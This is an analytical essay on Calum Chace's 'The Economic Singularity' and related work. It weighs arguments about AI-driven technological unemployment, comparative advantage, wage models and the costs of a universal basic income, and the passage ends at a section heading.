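# Calum Chace's "The Economic Singularity" and planning for a world without paid work

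## What is "The Economic Singularity", and how did it grow out of "Surviving AI"?

*The Economic Singularity* is a popular book by the British writer Calum Chace about what would become of people, and of capitalism, if machines took over paid work. The book came out in July 2016 with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Death of Capitalism*. It deals with technological unemployment, which here means lasting and widespread joblessness caused by machines taking over work. Chace uses "the economic singularity" to mean the point at which most people can no longer earn a living because machines do every paid task cheaper, better and faster.

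Chace began as a BBC journalist, then spent most of a thirty-year career in business as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive. The podcaster Danaylov notes in *Calum Chace on Surviving AI* (2016) that Chace retired in 2012 to write. In 2024 he co-founded Conscium, which checks the behaviour of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

### The thesis

Chace states his thesis near the start of the book, in a passage that the blog Pioneer Productions (2016) reprinted in a preview. He argues that technological unemployment "is not happening yet (or at least, not much)", but that it will happen in the next few decades and can be "a very good thing indeed" if people prepare for it and manage the transition well.

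The first part means that Chace was not extrapolating from the job figures of 2016, so healthy employment that year counted neither for nor against him. His case rests entirely on the forecast, which is vaguer than it sounds. Ten months earlier, in *Two Singularities*, Chace (2015) had written nearly the same sentence with a firmer date, "in the coming three decades", or by about 2045. The book has only "few" in place of "three". The number of people affected also varies. In *The Economic Singularity*, an article that shares the book's title and accompanied its launch, Chace (2016) says that most humans will become unemployable. A passage of the book itself, quoted by the economist Robin Hanson, refers to "a large minority of people – perhaps a majority". A country where 40% of adults cannot find work would need different plans from one where 95% cannot.

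Chace concedes in the launch article that most economists would call this the Luddite Fallacy, after the English machine-breakers of the early industrial revolution. It is more often called the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so that each automated job is lost for good. Chace accepts that automation has caused no lasting unemployment so far, but he thinks AI probably will.

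Chace also disagrees with the many people who share his forecast but see a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, equal and unconditional cash payment to everyone, as the remedy. He thinks people will need a UBI but that it will fall short, because a society in which machines do the work would still lack an economic system suited to it. This second claim is why the book is about a singularity and not only about unemployment.

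### "Surviving AI" and the two singularities

*The Economic Singularity* grew out of *Surviving AI*, Chace's earlier book on a different danger. Chace told Cocking, an interviewer for *Irish Tech News*, that science fiction had persuaded him intelligent machines were inevitable, "but not for millennia". Then in 1999 he read the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected them far sooner and seemed to Chace to ignore the possible downsides. Chace first wrote a novel about a conscious machine, *Pandora's Brain*, and then a short non-fiction guide, *Surviving AI: The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*. Goodreads lists the guide's publication date as July 29, 2015. It was launched that September, when Chace did fifteen BBC interviews in about a week.

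*Surviving AI* is mostly about superintelligence. Its four parts cover narrow AI, which does one kind of task; artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual task that an adult human can; superintelligence; and "Friendly AI", the project of making a superintelligence safe. Derek Sivers's reading notes, sive.rs' *Surviving AI*, outline the book's argument. An AGI can probably be built, because evolution, a powerful but inefficient process, has already produced brains. Nobody knows when it will happen; Chace allows that it could take centuries, but points out that serious scientists expect it in decades. His argument about safety is based on speed. Signals cross the brain at around 100 metres per second and travel through a computer at around 200 million, so a faithful copy of a brain in silicon might think two million times faster than the original. Such a machine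 could design better machines, and Chace sees no compelling reason for the improvement to stop at ten times human ability, or at a million. He doubts that a ban on research would hold, so the task is to make sure the first AGI is safe.

The technological singularity is the arrival of a machine intelligence far beyond the human, after which events cannot be foreseen. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which the normal rules break down. The standard example is a black hole, whose event horizon hides whatever lies beyond it. Chace had been wary of the term because it had a reputation as "rapture for nerds", a quasi-religious hope that a superintelligent machine would solve everything. In *Two Singularities* he credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) with changing that. Bostrom's warnings, which Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others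 took up, made the prospect respectable but much less hopeful.

Because the word "singularity" had been partly rehabilitated, Chace felt free to use it for two different events. The introduction to *Surviving AI* already describes an economic singularity alongside the technological one. It could end either with "an elite owning the means of production and suppressing the rest of us" or with an economy of radical abundance in which nobody has to work. Chace writes that he hopes and believes the second is possible.

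In *Two Singularities*, Chace explains why he calls this a singularity rather than just "mass unemployment". He argues that capitalism and liberal democracy have served people extremely well for two centuries, but he is not convinced that they will continue to do so once machines do the work. He also finds it very hard to see what should replace them, or how anyone could make the change without turmoil. He therefore calls it a singularity because the familiar rules stop applying and we can't see what comes afterward.

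The analogy is loose. A superintelligence would be unpredictable because it would be cleverer than anyone trying to predict it, and no amount of human study would change that. The economic singularity is hard to foresee for a more ordinary reason, which is that nobody has yet designed the institutions. This difference helps Chace more than it hurts him, because his call for planning makes sense only if planning can affect the future, and he says himself that people must try to peer into the haze.

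Chace's estimates also place the economic singularity before AGI. In November 2015 he told Roell, in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, that AGI was possible in "somewhere between 4 and 8 decades". He gave three decades for technological unemployment, so the gap would be at least ten years, and perhaps fifty. His jobless future therefore requires only machines that can do each paid task well enough, whether or not any single machine can do them all. By the following February he was calling this "the century of two singularities" and saying that people have to get both of them right, a slogan Danaylov picked out as a favourite line.

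### The 2016 book and its later versions

*The Economic Singularity* expands the second idea to 430 pages in paperback. Richard Leis, in an August 2016 Goodreads review, estimated that the first 60% of the book argues that machines will take many and eventually most jobs, using definitions, facts, anecdotes and careful footnotes. Chapters four and five then explore the resulting problems and possible solutions, including UBI, the search for meaning without jobs, and what Chace calls cohesion, meaning whether a society split between owners of machines and everyone else can hold together. Chapter six summarises scenarios. The last chapter offers fairly brief advice, chiefly to monitor and prepare, and ends by addressing the young. Another Goodreads reader, Atila Iamarino, described the book as looking further ahead than those on how algorithms already distort daily life, but less far than Bostrom's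 on superintelligence.

Chace (2018) combined the two books with new material in *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities*, published by the academic publisher Chapman & Hall. The volume has seventeen chapters in three sections, and covers the technological singularity first, although Chace expects it to happen second. Its economic section includes a chapter called "Protopian Un-forecast". "Protopian" describes a society that improves by small steps, and "un-forecast" is Chace's word for a short imagined future that he writes to help planning and says is not a prediction.

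New editions of the separate books also appeared alongside it. A library record shows a second edition of *The Economic Singularity* in 2018, still referring to the death of capitalism. The third edition of *Surviving AI* followed in 2020, and Chace's biography at London Futurists, the podcast he co-hosts, lists both books as being in their third editions.

At some point after that second edition, the subtitle of *The Economic Singularity* changed to *Artificial Intelligence and Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism*. The phrase plays on "fully automated luxury communism", a slogan of the British left, and Chace uses it for an economy in which machines make goods almost free while markets and private ownership remain. The subtitle had previously suggested that capitalism was dying, but now suggested that it would survive in comfort. The book's description changed much less. A listing for translators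 of the edition with the new subtitle still includes the 2016 blurb's claim that we will probably need "an entirely new economic system", which fits awkwardly with the survival of capitalism. The same listing claims 10,000 sales and shows finished translations in French, German, Portuguese and Spanish.

### Who coined the term?

Chace treats the phrase as his own. His list of media appearances refers to "what I call the Economic Singularity", and he told Roell in November 2015 that he had "started using" the word singularity for this earlier event. David Wood goes further on dw2blog (2024), saying that Chace coined the term, as does the 2026 episode page of the podcast Future Around & Find Out. Both are weak evidence, since Wood is Chace's co-host and the podcast was introducing him as a guest.

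Two other writers used the same phrase in print that autumn, with different meanings. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) used it for runaway growth. He examined the hypothesis that computing and AI will cross some boundary after which improvements cascade through the economy and growth accelerates sharply. Whether that can happen depends on how far information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour. If cheap computing can replace them, output can grow rapidly along with computing power; otherwise, the slow-growing inputs limit growth. Nordhaus built a growth model with this feature, ran several tests on it, and concluded that the singularity "is not near". Robin Hanson had already used "singularity" in a similar sense in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, for a leap in growth that human-level machines would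 set off.

Nordhaus's findings don't directly test Chace's argument, because a takeoff in growth and the loss of most jobs to machines could each happen without the other. But the two ideas share a mechanism, since replacing workers with software is one case of the substitution Nordhaus was looking for. He found too little of it to suggest that a takeoff was close.

The American journalist Steven Hill used "economic singularity" to mean a collapse of demand in *Raw Deal*, his polemic against Uber and the freelance economy. Reason's *In Defense of Freelancing* summarises his view as a technology elite capturing so much of the wealth that the economy implodes from too few jobs and too little consumer spending. Washington Monthly also reported Hill's use of the phrase in November 2015. Both Hill's and Chace's versions involve job losses, but Hill's tipping point comes when customers run out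 of money, and much of the damage in his version comes from bad jobs rather than vanished ones.

Going by the published dates, Chace was narrowly first. His *Two Singularities* article appeared on September 3, 2015, and *Surviving AI* may have been on sale five weeks earlier. One version of Nordhaus's paper is dated September 9. *Raw Deal* came out in October, but Hill had a title, a publisher and a publication month for it by mid-July, so much of the text probably existed before anyone could have read *Surviving AI*. With gaps this short, borrowing in any direction looks unlikely. Chace can fairly claim the meaning he gave the phrase, but his claim to the words themselves is weaker because the pairing is obvious enough that people keep arriving at it. For example, Futurism's *New Futurist Fear* reports the engineer Kevin Morris using "economic singularity" for the automation of all jobs,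 which is very close to Chace's sense.

### Reception

Most of the praise comes from endorsements of the kind authors and publishers collect for a cover. Chace's own page for *The Economic Singularity* carries endorsements from the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, the former BBC economics correspondent Hugh Pym and Wood, among others. The most careful is from Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who values such books "not because the future will necessarily happen exactly in the way described" but because people should be ready if it does. The most prominent endorser, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, endorsed the 2018 volume, not the 2016 book. He wrote that Chace's principal argument, which he described as the need to prepare now, "seems to be correct", but he did not endorse a date.

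The actor and writer Stephen Fry mentioned *The Economic Singularity*, apparently unprompted, in a keynote at Bell Labs in October 2017. Chace, who was delighted, reports the mention but doesn't say what Fry thought of the thesis. At about the same time, Chace helped found the Economic Singularity Club, a London think tank that tries to persuade people to take widespread unemployability seriously. Accounts date its founding to either 2017 or 2018. *Calum Chace keynote speaker*, a page from the speakers' agency GSpeakers, gives 2018. The club, also called the Economic Singularity Foundation, published *Stories from 2045*, a collection of short stories by its members.

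Goodreads users rated both books moderately well. *The Economic Singularity* averages about 3.8 out of 5 from 598 ratings, and *Surviving AI* about 3.9 from 608. A few of the written reviews come from people who received free copies. Sivers gave *Surviving AI* six out of ten and called it a good place to start for someone who knows nothing about AI. The blogger Callan, in *Surviving AI, by Calum Chase*, found it sober, balanced and easier to read than Bostrom. A more critical Goodreads reviewer complained about the missing index, footnotes that lead only to web pages, and a closing chapter so full of "perhaps" and "might" that it said almost nothing.

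Leis thought the long argument in *The Economic Singularity* that jobs will be lost would suit newcomers, but wanted more about the singularity itself and found the solutions thin. Hanson, who wrote the most searching independent review, doubted that the argument succeeds at all.

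## Why does Chace think that this wave of automation is different?

Hanson's doubts begin with history, and Chace mostly agrees with the economists about it. People have long expected machines to take their jobs. Chace recounts in the 2018 book that Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for a knitting machine around 1590 because it would put her subjects out of work. Such fears have so far proved wrong in the long run, and economists can explain why.

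Suppose a machine halves the cost of making a shirt. The factory lays off some of its staff, the price drops, and customers either buy more shirts or have money left for something else, which somebody has to make. People who commit the lump of labour fallacy overlook this extra spending. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), a study of the American labour market since 1850, found that technology did not directly create more jobs than it eliminated in any decade. It attributes the continued growth in jobs almost entirely to higher productivity giving people and firms more to spend. According to *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, farming supplied more than 40% of American jobs in 1880 and supplies less than 2% now, while professional work grew from under 15% a century ago to 45%. In February 2016, five months before Chace's book came out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published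 an essay saying we should be confident that unemployment in 2040 will be much like it was then.

This argument shows that automation need not reduce the total amount of work, but not who will do the new work. Chace's (2025) main reply is that demand will grow and create jobs, but nothing guarantees that people will get them instead of machines. Gerald Huff, then a software engineer at Tesla, made the same point in 2015 in *Don't fear the robot economy*, using the example of a downloaded song, which takes almost no labour to supply to one more customer. In the past, the new jobs went to people because machines couldn't do them. Chace accepts that nearly everyone can find work as long as some such jobs remain, so he expects the losses to come suddenly, when those jobs run out. He therefore disagrees with the economists only about whether there will always be jobs that machines can't do.

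### The three premises

Hanson's review quotes the passage in which Chace sets out his case. It has three premises:

1. Machines can, in principle, do the mental and manual tasks that make up people's jobs.
2. Machine intelligence is approaching or overtaking people's ability to take in, process and pass on information in images and ordinary language.
3. Machine intelligence is improving exponentially, and although the rate may slow a little, it will stay very fast.

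Chace argues that anyone who grants these claims has to accept that mass unemployability within a few decades is "at least possible". That is much weaker than the book's thesis that it will happen. Hanson immediately grants the possibility and asks for a reason to think it likely. The thesis therefore depends mostly on Chace's supporting arguments.

### Muscle, minds and horses

Chace's main reason is that earlier machines replaced muscle. In *Economists can be surprisingly dangerous*, he argues that the workers they displaced could move into mental work, which was often safer and more interesting. Most people now earn their living by taking in information, processing it and passing it on. If machines learn to do that too, it is hard to see what work people would turn to next.

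In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, the economist Brad DeLong better explains why the old machines were good for workers. Every machine from the potter's wheel to the jet engine needed something to control it, and the human brain was by far the best controller. More machines therefore meant more demand for brains. That no longer follows if machines can control themselves, and DeLong thinks economists who reassure the public have not faced up to this.

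Both writers illustrate the danger with horses, whose only contribution to work was muscle power. Chace's blog article gives about 25 million working horses on American farms in 1900 and none today. His 2025 article gives 22 million horses pulling vehicles in 1915 and two million horses in the country now. The two counts presumably cover different animals, but both show a fall of more than 90%. Chace calls the high point "peak horse" and asks whether "peak human" is next.

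DeLong uses the horse to attack the economists' argument that cheaper goods leave consumers with more to spend, and that this spending creates work for whoever the machine displaced. The same argument would have protected horses, but people eventually had no reason to keep a horse because it produced less than its feed and care cost.

The analogy with horses shows that a whole class of workers can lose its economic value, but it is a poor guide to what would then happen to people. Unlike horses, people can own machines, vote to tax them and learn to operate them. A person whose work is worth little can still live well on income from elsewhere, whereas a horse depended entirely on its owner. The analogy therefore leaves open what a society of voters would do if their work lost its value.

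### Creativity, empathy and new kinds of job

Economists often reply that people will work alongside machines and supply what machines lack, usually creativity and empathy. Chace calls such a team a "centaur", a term from chess that he credits to Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

In the launch article, Chace answers that most people are not exceptionally creative at work, and that machines can be creative anyway, since creativity means combining ideas in a new way and does not require consciousness. His example is a DeepMind program that taught itself Atari games and found its own way to win one of them. Huff's numbers support the first claim. Creative occupations such as writing, design and music made up about 1% of American employment, and scientists and engineers together less than 2.5%, so tens of millions of people could never have followed the advice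 to "be creative". But the centaur argument requires only that a person add something worth paying for to the machine's work, which doesn't take exceptional talent. An ordinary office worker would meet that requirement by catching the machine's mistakes, as long as it still makes some.

Chace concedes that machines have no empathy and probably won't unless someone builds a conscious AGI, but he thinks they can fake it well enough. He points to machine therapists and to Paro, a robotic baby seal that many patients adore. These examples show that some people accept a substitute, but not how many would choose one over a human at a similar price.

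Chace says past experience gives no reason to expect jobs that nobody has imagined yet, because 80% of the occupations in American labour statistics existed in 1900, and 90% of people work in those occupations. Huff had published nearly identical figures the year before, using a baseline of one hundred years ago.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, seem to have found the opposite. They estimate that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. Counting from 1900, as Chace does, could only add more new titles and so widen the gap between the two results.

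Most of the difference comes from how finely each side sorts jobs. Published census tables use several hundred broad occupations. Autor and colleagues searched the internal index of roughly 30,000 detailed titles that clerks use to classify what people write on their census forms. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was added to this index in 2000, inside a broad group for computer scientists and systems analysts, and "Sommelier" was added in 2010. A sommelier counts as new work in the detailed index but as a kind of waiter in a broad table, and waiters were already common in 1900.

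The 60% is also based on estimates that Autor and colleagues call approximate. The Census Bureau doesn't count the workers under each detailed title, so they had to infer the numbers. If 60 of the 100 titles in an occupation are new, they assign 60% of its workers to new work. When they checked this method against complete records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than one for one. They also say that new work is often a new specialism or a niche that has grown, and seldom a fundamentally new human activity.

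Both findings can be true, and Chace is right that the broad categories are old. They also rarely disappear. Reason's *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs?* reports the economist James Bessen's finding that automation has eliminated only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, the elevator operator. But a category can survive while nearly everyone leaves it, as farming did, so its age is a poor guide to how many people it will employ.

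A bigger problem for Chace is that the economists can accept his statistic and keep their conclusion. ITIF says that growth in existing occupations, more than the invention of new ones, replaced the lost jobs. Displaced farm workers could find work as long as shops, offices and hospitals hired more people. Huff recognises this and draws a stronger argument from the same data. He argues that for a century people moved into old jobs that machines could not yet do, and that machines are now learning to do those jobs. The age of the jobs then hardly matters, and the argument depends again on the second premise.

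Autor and colleagues do offer Chace some evidence that was not available in 2016. They used patents to separate inventions that substitute for workers' tasks from inventions that improve what workers produce. The first kind reduced employment in the occupations it affected and created no new work. Its effect also seems to have grown stronger over the past four decades, while the benefit from the second kind has not, although they warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

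### Could the premises have been true for centuries?

Hanson's main objection is that Chace's premises give no timeline. He says that it has always been possible in principle to automate jobs, and that machines have been "approaching" human ability, slowly but exponentially, for centuries and may have centuries to go. He adds that Chace's main evidence is a set of impressive demonstrations, the same kind of evidence people have cited in every previous automation boom.

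The arithmetic supports Hanson. An exponential trend gives a date only if one knows how quickly the quantity doubles and how far it has to go. Chace gives a doubling time in his blog article, where he says that machines become twice as good about every eighteen months. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement takes fifteen years, a millionfold improvement thirty, and a trillionfold improvement sixty. His timescale of three decades therefore implies that machines need to become at most about a million times better than they were in 2015 to do most jobs, and he gives no reason for choosing that figure over the others. It also isn't clear what should be measured. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, which is similar to a single H100, a chip used to run AI, so if raw computing power were the right measure,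 machines would have no distance left to cover.

Hanson (2015) also observes, in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years with little change in the rate at which machines displaced workers. He infers that jobs differ hugely in the computing power needed to automate them. If jobs were spread about evenly over a scale where each step needs ten times more computing than the last, and computing grew tenfold every five years, then each five years would remove only one step's worth of jobs. Mass unemployment would require a large clump of jobs at the same point on the scale, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect one.

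One answer Chace could give is that his second premise was not true in earlier centuries. In 1900, no machine was approaching human ability to read a letter or recognise a face in any useful sense, but by 2016 machines were classifying faces better than people did. Hanson can apply "approaching" to both cases only by making the word so broad that it means very little.

The other answer gives a reason to expect job losses to come close together. Chace says that most people earn a living by recognising images, understanding speech and handling language. If so, jobs that look very different, such as claims handler and receptionist, depend on the same few abilities, and a machine that acquired them would come close to being able to do all of those jobs at about the same time. Chace doesn't put it in these terms, but it is his best reply. Its weakness is that jobs also involve many smaller tasks,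 and any one of them may keep a person employed.

Evidence from the years just after the book did not settle whether this wave is different. *Automation As Colonization Wave* (Hanson, 2019) reported no noticeable change over twenty years in the factors that predict which jobs become more automated. A new kind of automation should eventually change those factors. But Chace had said the effect was still to come, and the data end before chatbots could write.

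Hanson's timetable looks weaker than his objection. He informally asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way to human level. At a constant rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. This estimate leaves out the acceleration in Chace's third premise, although Hanson says the researchers had noticed none. He was confident enough to offer Chace a bet at long odds. By 2025, Chace could list translation and simple marketing copy among the jobs that machines did entirely in some settings, which is hard to reconcile with a timetable of centuries. Hanson is right that the premises don't imply a date, but that doesn't mean the date is far away.

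### From cheaper machines to no jobs

Employers might still hire people even if machines become better and cheaper at everything, because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does what it is relatively best at, even if one is worse at everything.

Suppose a machine costs $20 an hour to run and can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in that time. In an hour, a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine is a hundred times faster at reports but only ten times faster at meals, so the person should cook. Each meal she cooks frees six minutes of machine time, enough for ten more reports, which gives an employer a reason to hire her.

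The machine can cook the same meal for $2, so nobody will pay her more than about $2 for the hour it takes her. If the machine's running cost falls to $5, the most she can earn falls to 50 cents. If the minimum wage is higher than that, she has no job at all. Comparative advantage therefore implies that there will still be work for people, but that work, like the horse's, can be worth less than the worker's keep. So it doesn't rule out the economic singularity, which Chace defines by whether most people can earn a living.

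Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, makes this argument with a standard model of production:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, extra labour lowers the wage. Barnett treats AGI as a large increase in labour. If a is 0.6, for example, ten times as much labour with nothing else changed cuts the wage by about 60%.

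If capital also grew tenfold and a and b added up to 1, the wage would return to where it started, and better technology could raise it further. For these reasons, Barnett thinks wages may well hold up or rise for years. In the long run, he worries about land and energy, which investment can't expand indefinitely. With a fixed input like land, a and b add up to less than 1. If b is 0.3, growing labour and capital tenfold together still lowers the wage by about a fifth. Only better technology can make up the loss, and he expects technological progress to slow eventually as it nears physical limits.

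In a human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence, the minimum needed to stay alive, because the workforce would shrink. AGI would remove that floor, since machines need only energy and upkeep. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He calls these guesses, and they cover only wages, so people might still live comfortably on dividends or welfare.

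In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) starts from a similar point but reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost, and that computing power grows without limit. Wages then settle at or below the value of the computing needed to replace the worker, which is the general form of the $2 ceiling. But computing always has other uses, so its value doesn't fall to zero, and neither do wages. Average wages end up higher than before AGI. Labour's share of national income still shrinks towards zero, because nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computers. Barnett's pessimism depends on a fixed stock of land, which Restrepo's model doesn't include, so much of their disagreement is about whether something essential stays scarce.

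The ceiling exists only where people accept a machine's work as a substitute. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects human work to last because people won't accept that substitute for many services. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, he argues, people will spend more on things whose value depends on a person having provided them, such as teaching, care, hospitality and craft. In an experiment with art prints, making a work exclusive raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-generated ones by 21%. Imas also cites Starbucks, which rolled back automation and hired more baristas after deciding that customers wanted hospitality. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall. His argument also depends on customers having money to spend, and those customers might mostly be the owners of machines. Hanson thinks markets could cope with that.

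This directly challenges Chace's claim that faked empathy will be enough, and neither man has much evidence about what people would choose once the machines are very good. Restrepo sides with Chace here. He doubts that anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless machine matched the best therapists in the world. The economist Philip Trammell raises a different problem in a comment under Imas's essay. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers receive almost none of what people spend. He thinks this is because inventors kept coming up with other things to buy.

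## What does Chace propose for income, meaning and the transition?

Chace accepts that if most people can no longer earn a living, something like a UBI will have to support them. Even in 2015 he didn't expect this to be the hard part. In *Two Singularities*, he argued that Europeans already live with a welfare safety net, and that Americans, despite their dislike of anything resembling socialism, would quickly accept a UBI once most of them were undeniably unemployable. He worried more about a country where most people live on state handouts while a small minority owns most of the wealth and does all the remaining business.

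Chace calls this the problem of cohesion. He thinks the minority would feel an "immense temptation" to separate itself from everyone else, both economically and by enhancing its own minds and bodies. He borrows a name for the outcome from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has said that humanity may divide into "the gods and the useless". According to Lindsay, a Goodreads reviewer, the 2016 book also predicts that social mobility will stop, leaving people with only what they own when the machines take over.

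A UBI would do little about this. It would give the majority an income but no assets, and people without jobs can't strike, so their only remaining power would be their votes. The biological half of the worry is much more speculative than the economic half, because it depends on enhancements that don't yet exist and would have to remain too expensive for most people.

### Star Trek and the use of scenarios

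Chace's hopeful answer is what he calls the Star Trek economy. In the television series, energy costs almost nothing and machines called replicators make food and other objects from whatever matter is available, so nobody needs money. Chace points to *Abundance* (2012), in which Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler argue that technology could make such a world possible fairly soon.

In "Generous Google", one of Chace's scenarios for the transition, a handful of technology firms produce most of the world's GDP and agree to fund a global UBI to prevent social collapse. He doubts the economics, since competitors usually erode exceptional profits and regulators tend to go after firms that escape competition.

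In one of his un-forecasts, Chace imagines a frightened government paying a higher rate of benefit to people who give up their jobs to others. These "job sacrificers" stay in their homes while the state covers the bills, and a group of technology companies gives them free films, music and games. Governments then negotiate to make basic food, clothing, housing and transport free for the jobless. People still in work keep buying luxury versions, and their spending sustains innovation. Even in this optimistic story, a gulf opens between the jobless and the employed, and nobody has an acceptable way to close it.

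Chace writes these stories because he thinks people who have worked through several futures will react faster when one of them starts to happen. That is a good reason to write them, but a story can skip the difficult step. In this one, Chace never explains where the government finds the money for all those household bills.

### What would a basic income cost?

Chace discusses the cost of a UBI in *What's wrong with UBI?* (2017), drawing on the British economist John Kay. In *The basics of basic income* (2017), Kay argues that a basic income is either too low to live on or too expensive to provide. Andrew Hood of the Institute for Fiscal Studies had similarly told Harford, in *Could an income for all provide the ultimate safety net?* (2016), that a UBI would either be much less generous than existing benefits or cost much more.

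Kay reduces the problem to one line, which he credits to the economist James Tobin:

t = x + 25

Here x is the basic income as a percentage of GDP per head, and t is the average tax rate needed to pay for it, also as a percentage of GDP. Giving everyone x% of GDP per head costs x% of GDP. The 25 is Kay's rough allowance for other government spending, such as health, schools, defence and debt interest.

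The sum is harder to make work with current British figures. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expects welfare spending of £353 billion in 2026–27, according to EconoTimes' *UK Budget Forecast Puts Welfare Spending on Track to Reach £431 Billion* (2026). Newswav's *Spring statement 2026* (2026) gives forecast borrowing for the same year as £115.5 billion, or 3.6% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about £3.2 trillion and puts welfare at about 11% of it. Total public spending is 44 to 45% of GDP, according to Newswav's *Tax, spending and investment*, so everything other than welfare takes about 33%, well above Kay's 25%. Debt interest is part of the reason. It rose from 1.7% of GDP in 2019–20 to 3.6% in 2024–25, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026).

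With a population of about 70 million, three levels of UBI would cost roughly this much, if each replaced every existing benefit and state pension:

| Yearly payment per person | Total cost | Share of GDP | All public spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £350 billion | 11% | 44% |
| £12,500 | £875 billion | 27% | 61% |
| £20,000 | £1,400 billion | 44% | 77% |

The first row is what Britain could pay without spending more than it does now. The second is about the level of the full state pension, so a pensioner with no other income would lose more than half their income under the first row. Scrapping the tax-free income allowance, which Kay valued at about 3% of GDP, would add only about £1,400 to each person's £5,000. Paying children half would cut the total by about a tenth. None of the rows includes extra money for disability or high rents, and all assume that people keep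 working and paying tax as before. Chace expects many of the rich to leave any country that tried it.

Kay's dilemma holds for Britain today, but it weakens if machines make the country much richer. If GDP tripled while prices and population stayed the same, the £12,500 payment would cost about 9% of GDP, less than welfare costs now. Harford is scathing about UBI as a present-day policy, but he thinks it makes perfect sense in an economy where automation produces plenty while millions earn little.

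Growth doesn't help, however, if the aim is to keep people from falling far behind. A payment worth 27% of GDP per head costs 27% of GDP at any level of wealth. A richer Britain could easily guarantee everyone today's state pension, but keeping the gap between the jobless and the owners from widening would still take the same share of the economy. Chace needs the more expensive version because he is concerned with cohesion.

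### From "basic" to "comfortable"

In 2017, Chace proposed replacing universal basic income with a "Progressive Comfortable Income" for those who need it. He objected to "universal" because paying Bill Gates or Rupert Murdoch would waste money, and to "basic" because people who can never work again won't be content with a very modest income. He admitted that somebody still had to work out how to pay for his proposal.

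In the example he uses there, 40% of people can't find work, and targeting saves a lot of money because the other 60% get nothing. It would save very little if 95% couldn't find work. The scheme therefore suits a partial loss of jobs better than the economic singularity. It would also need officials to establish who is in need. Kay went through the adjustments this requires, for age, disability, housing and earnings, and concluded that the result looks very much like the welfare system most countries already have.

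By September 2025, Chace had a different objection to "universal", which was that people's needs differ. A single mother raising a disabled child, he wrote, needs more than a young person starting out. He still wanted massive redistribution from whoever owns the machines. He considered nationalising them, but thought wholly socialised economies perform badly. He also thought a global body would have to own them, since otherwise a few governments would hold everything. He preferred to keep the machines privately owned and tax the owners enough to give everyone on the planet a generous income.

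Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism is supposed to make that tax bearable. Labour is the largest cost in most products, and automation removes it. Solar power should push energy costs towards zero, and AI should cut waste in production. Chace's model is Spotify, which has made music almost free to listen to. He wants people to work out how to build a "Clothify" and a "Constructify".

Spotify is a favorable example because a song can be copied, so one more listener costs it almost nothing, while one more house needs a plot of land. Kay notes that housing is the largest item in nearly every household's budget. Cheap robots could lower the cost of building, but they can't make more land in London, and people who spend less on everything else may bid more for it. Chace concedes part of this in a mid-2026 discussion paper, writing that land, raw materials and energy would still cost something and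 that prices would remain useful for discouraging waste.

### Do the owners need customers?

Chace also argues that owners have a selfish reason to pay. If they retreated to fortified islands and let everyone else starve, they would have no customers and their machines would be useless. The 2016 book has an earlier version of this argument, in which rising unemployment cuts demand faster than automation cuts prices, so the economy contracts until "something will have to be done".

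Hanson replies that an economy can do fine if average demand is high and growing, even while median demand falls. For example, ten households might each earn and spend £30,000 a year. Automation then cuts the income of nine to £10,000 and raises that of the tenth, which owns the machines, to £410,000. Average income has risen to £50,000, while the median has fallen to £10,000. If the rich household spends or invests its income, businesses sell more overall, with fewer sales of family cars and more of yachts, rockets and data centres.

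If the rich household hoards its money, demand can fall, and governments may have to step in. That fall in demand would come from saving, so owners could reverse it by buying things for themselves. Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers*, describes a bleaker possibility in which companies compete for the business of AI agents and human customers stop mattering.

The customer argument also fails as bookkeeping. Suppose an owner pays £100 in tax, the state gives it to a jobless woman, and she spends it all in the owner's shop. The owner has the £100 back but has given away £100 worth of goods. Abundance helps because the gift is cheap if the goods cost almost nothing to make, but it's still a gift. Any single owner would do better to let the other owners pay the tax.

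In 2017 Chace made a stronger argument, that a large population of angry and desperate people is a security threat to everyone else. Hanson doesn't rebut this in his reply, since he accepts that the political system may have problems even where markets cope. The owners would share because voters and governments forced them to, and it is uncertain how long voters could do that once the economy no longer depends on their work.

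### The 2026 scenario

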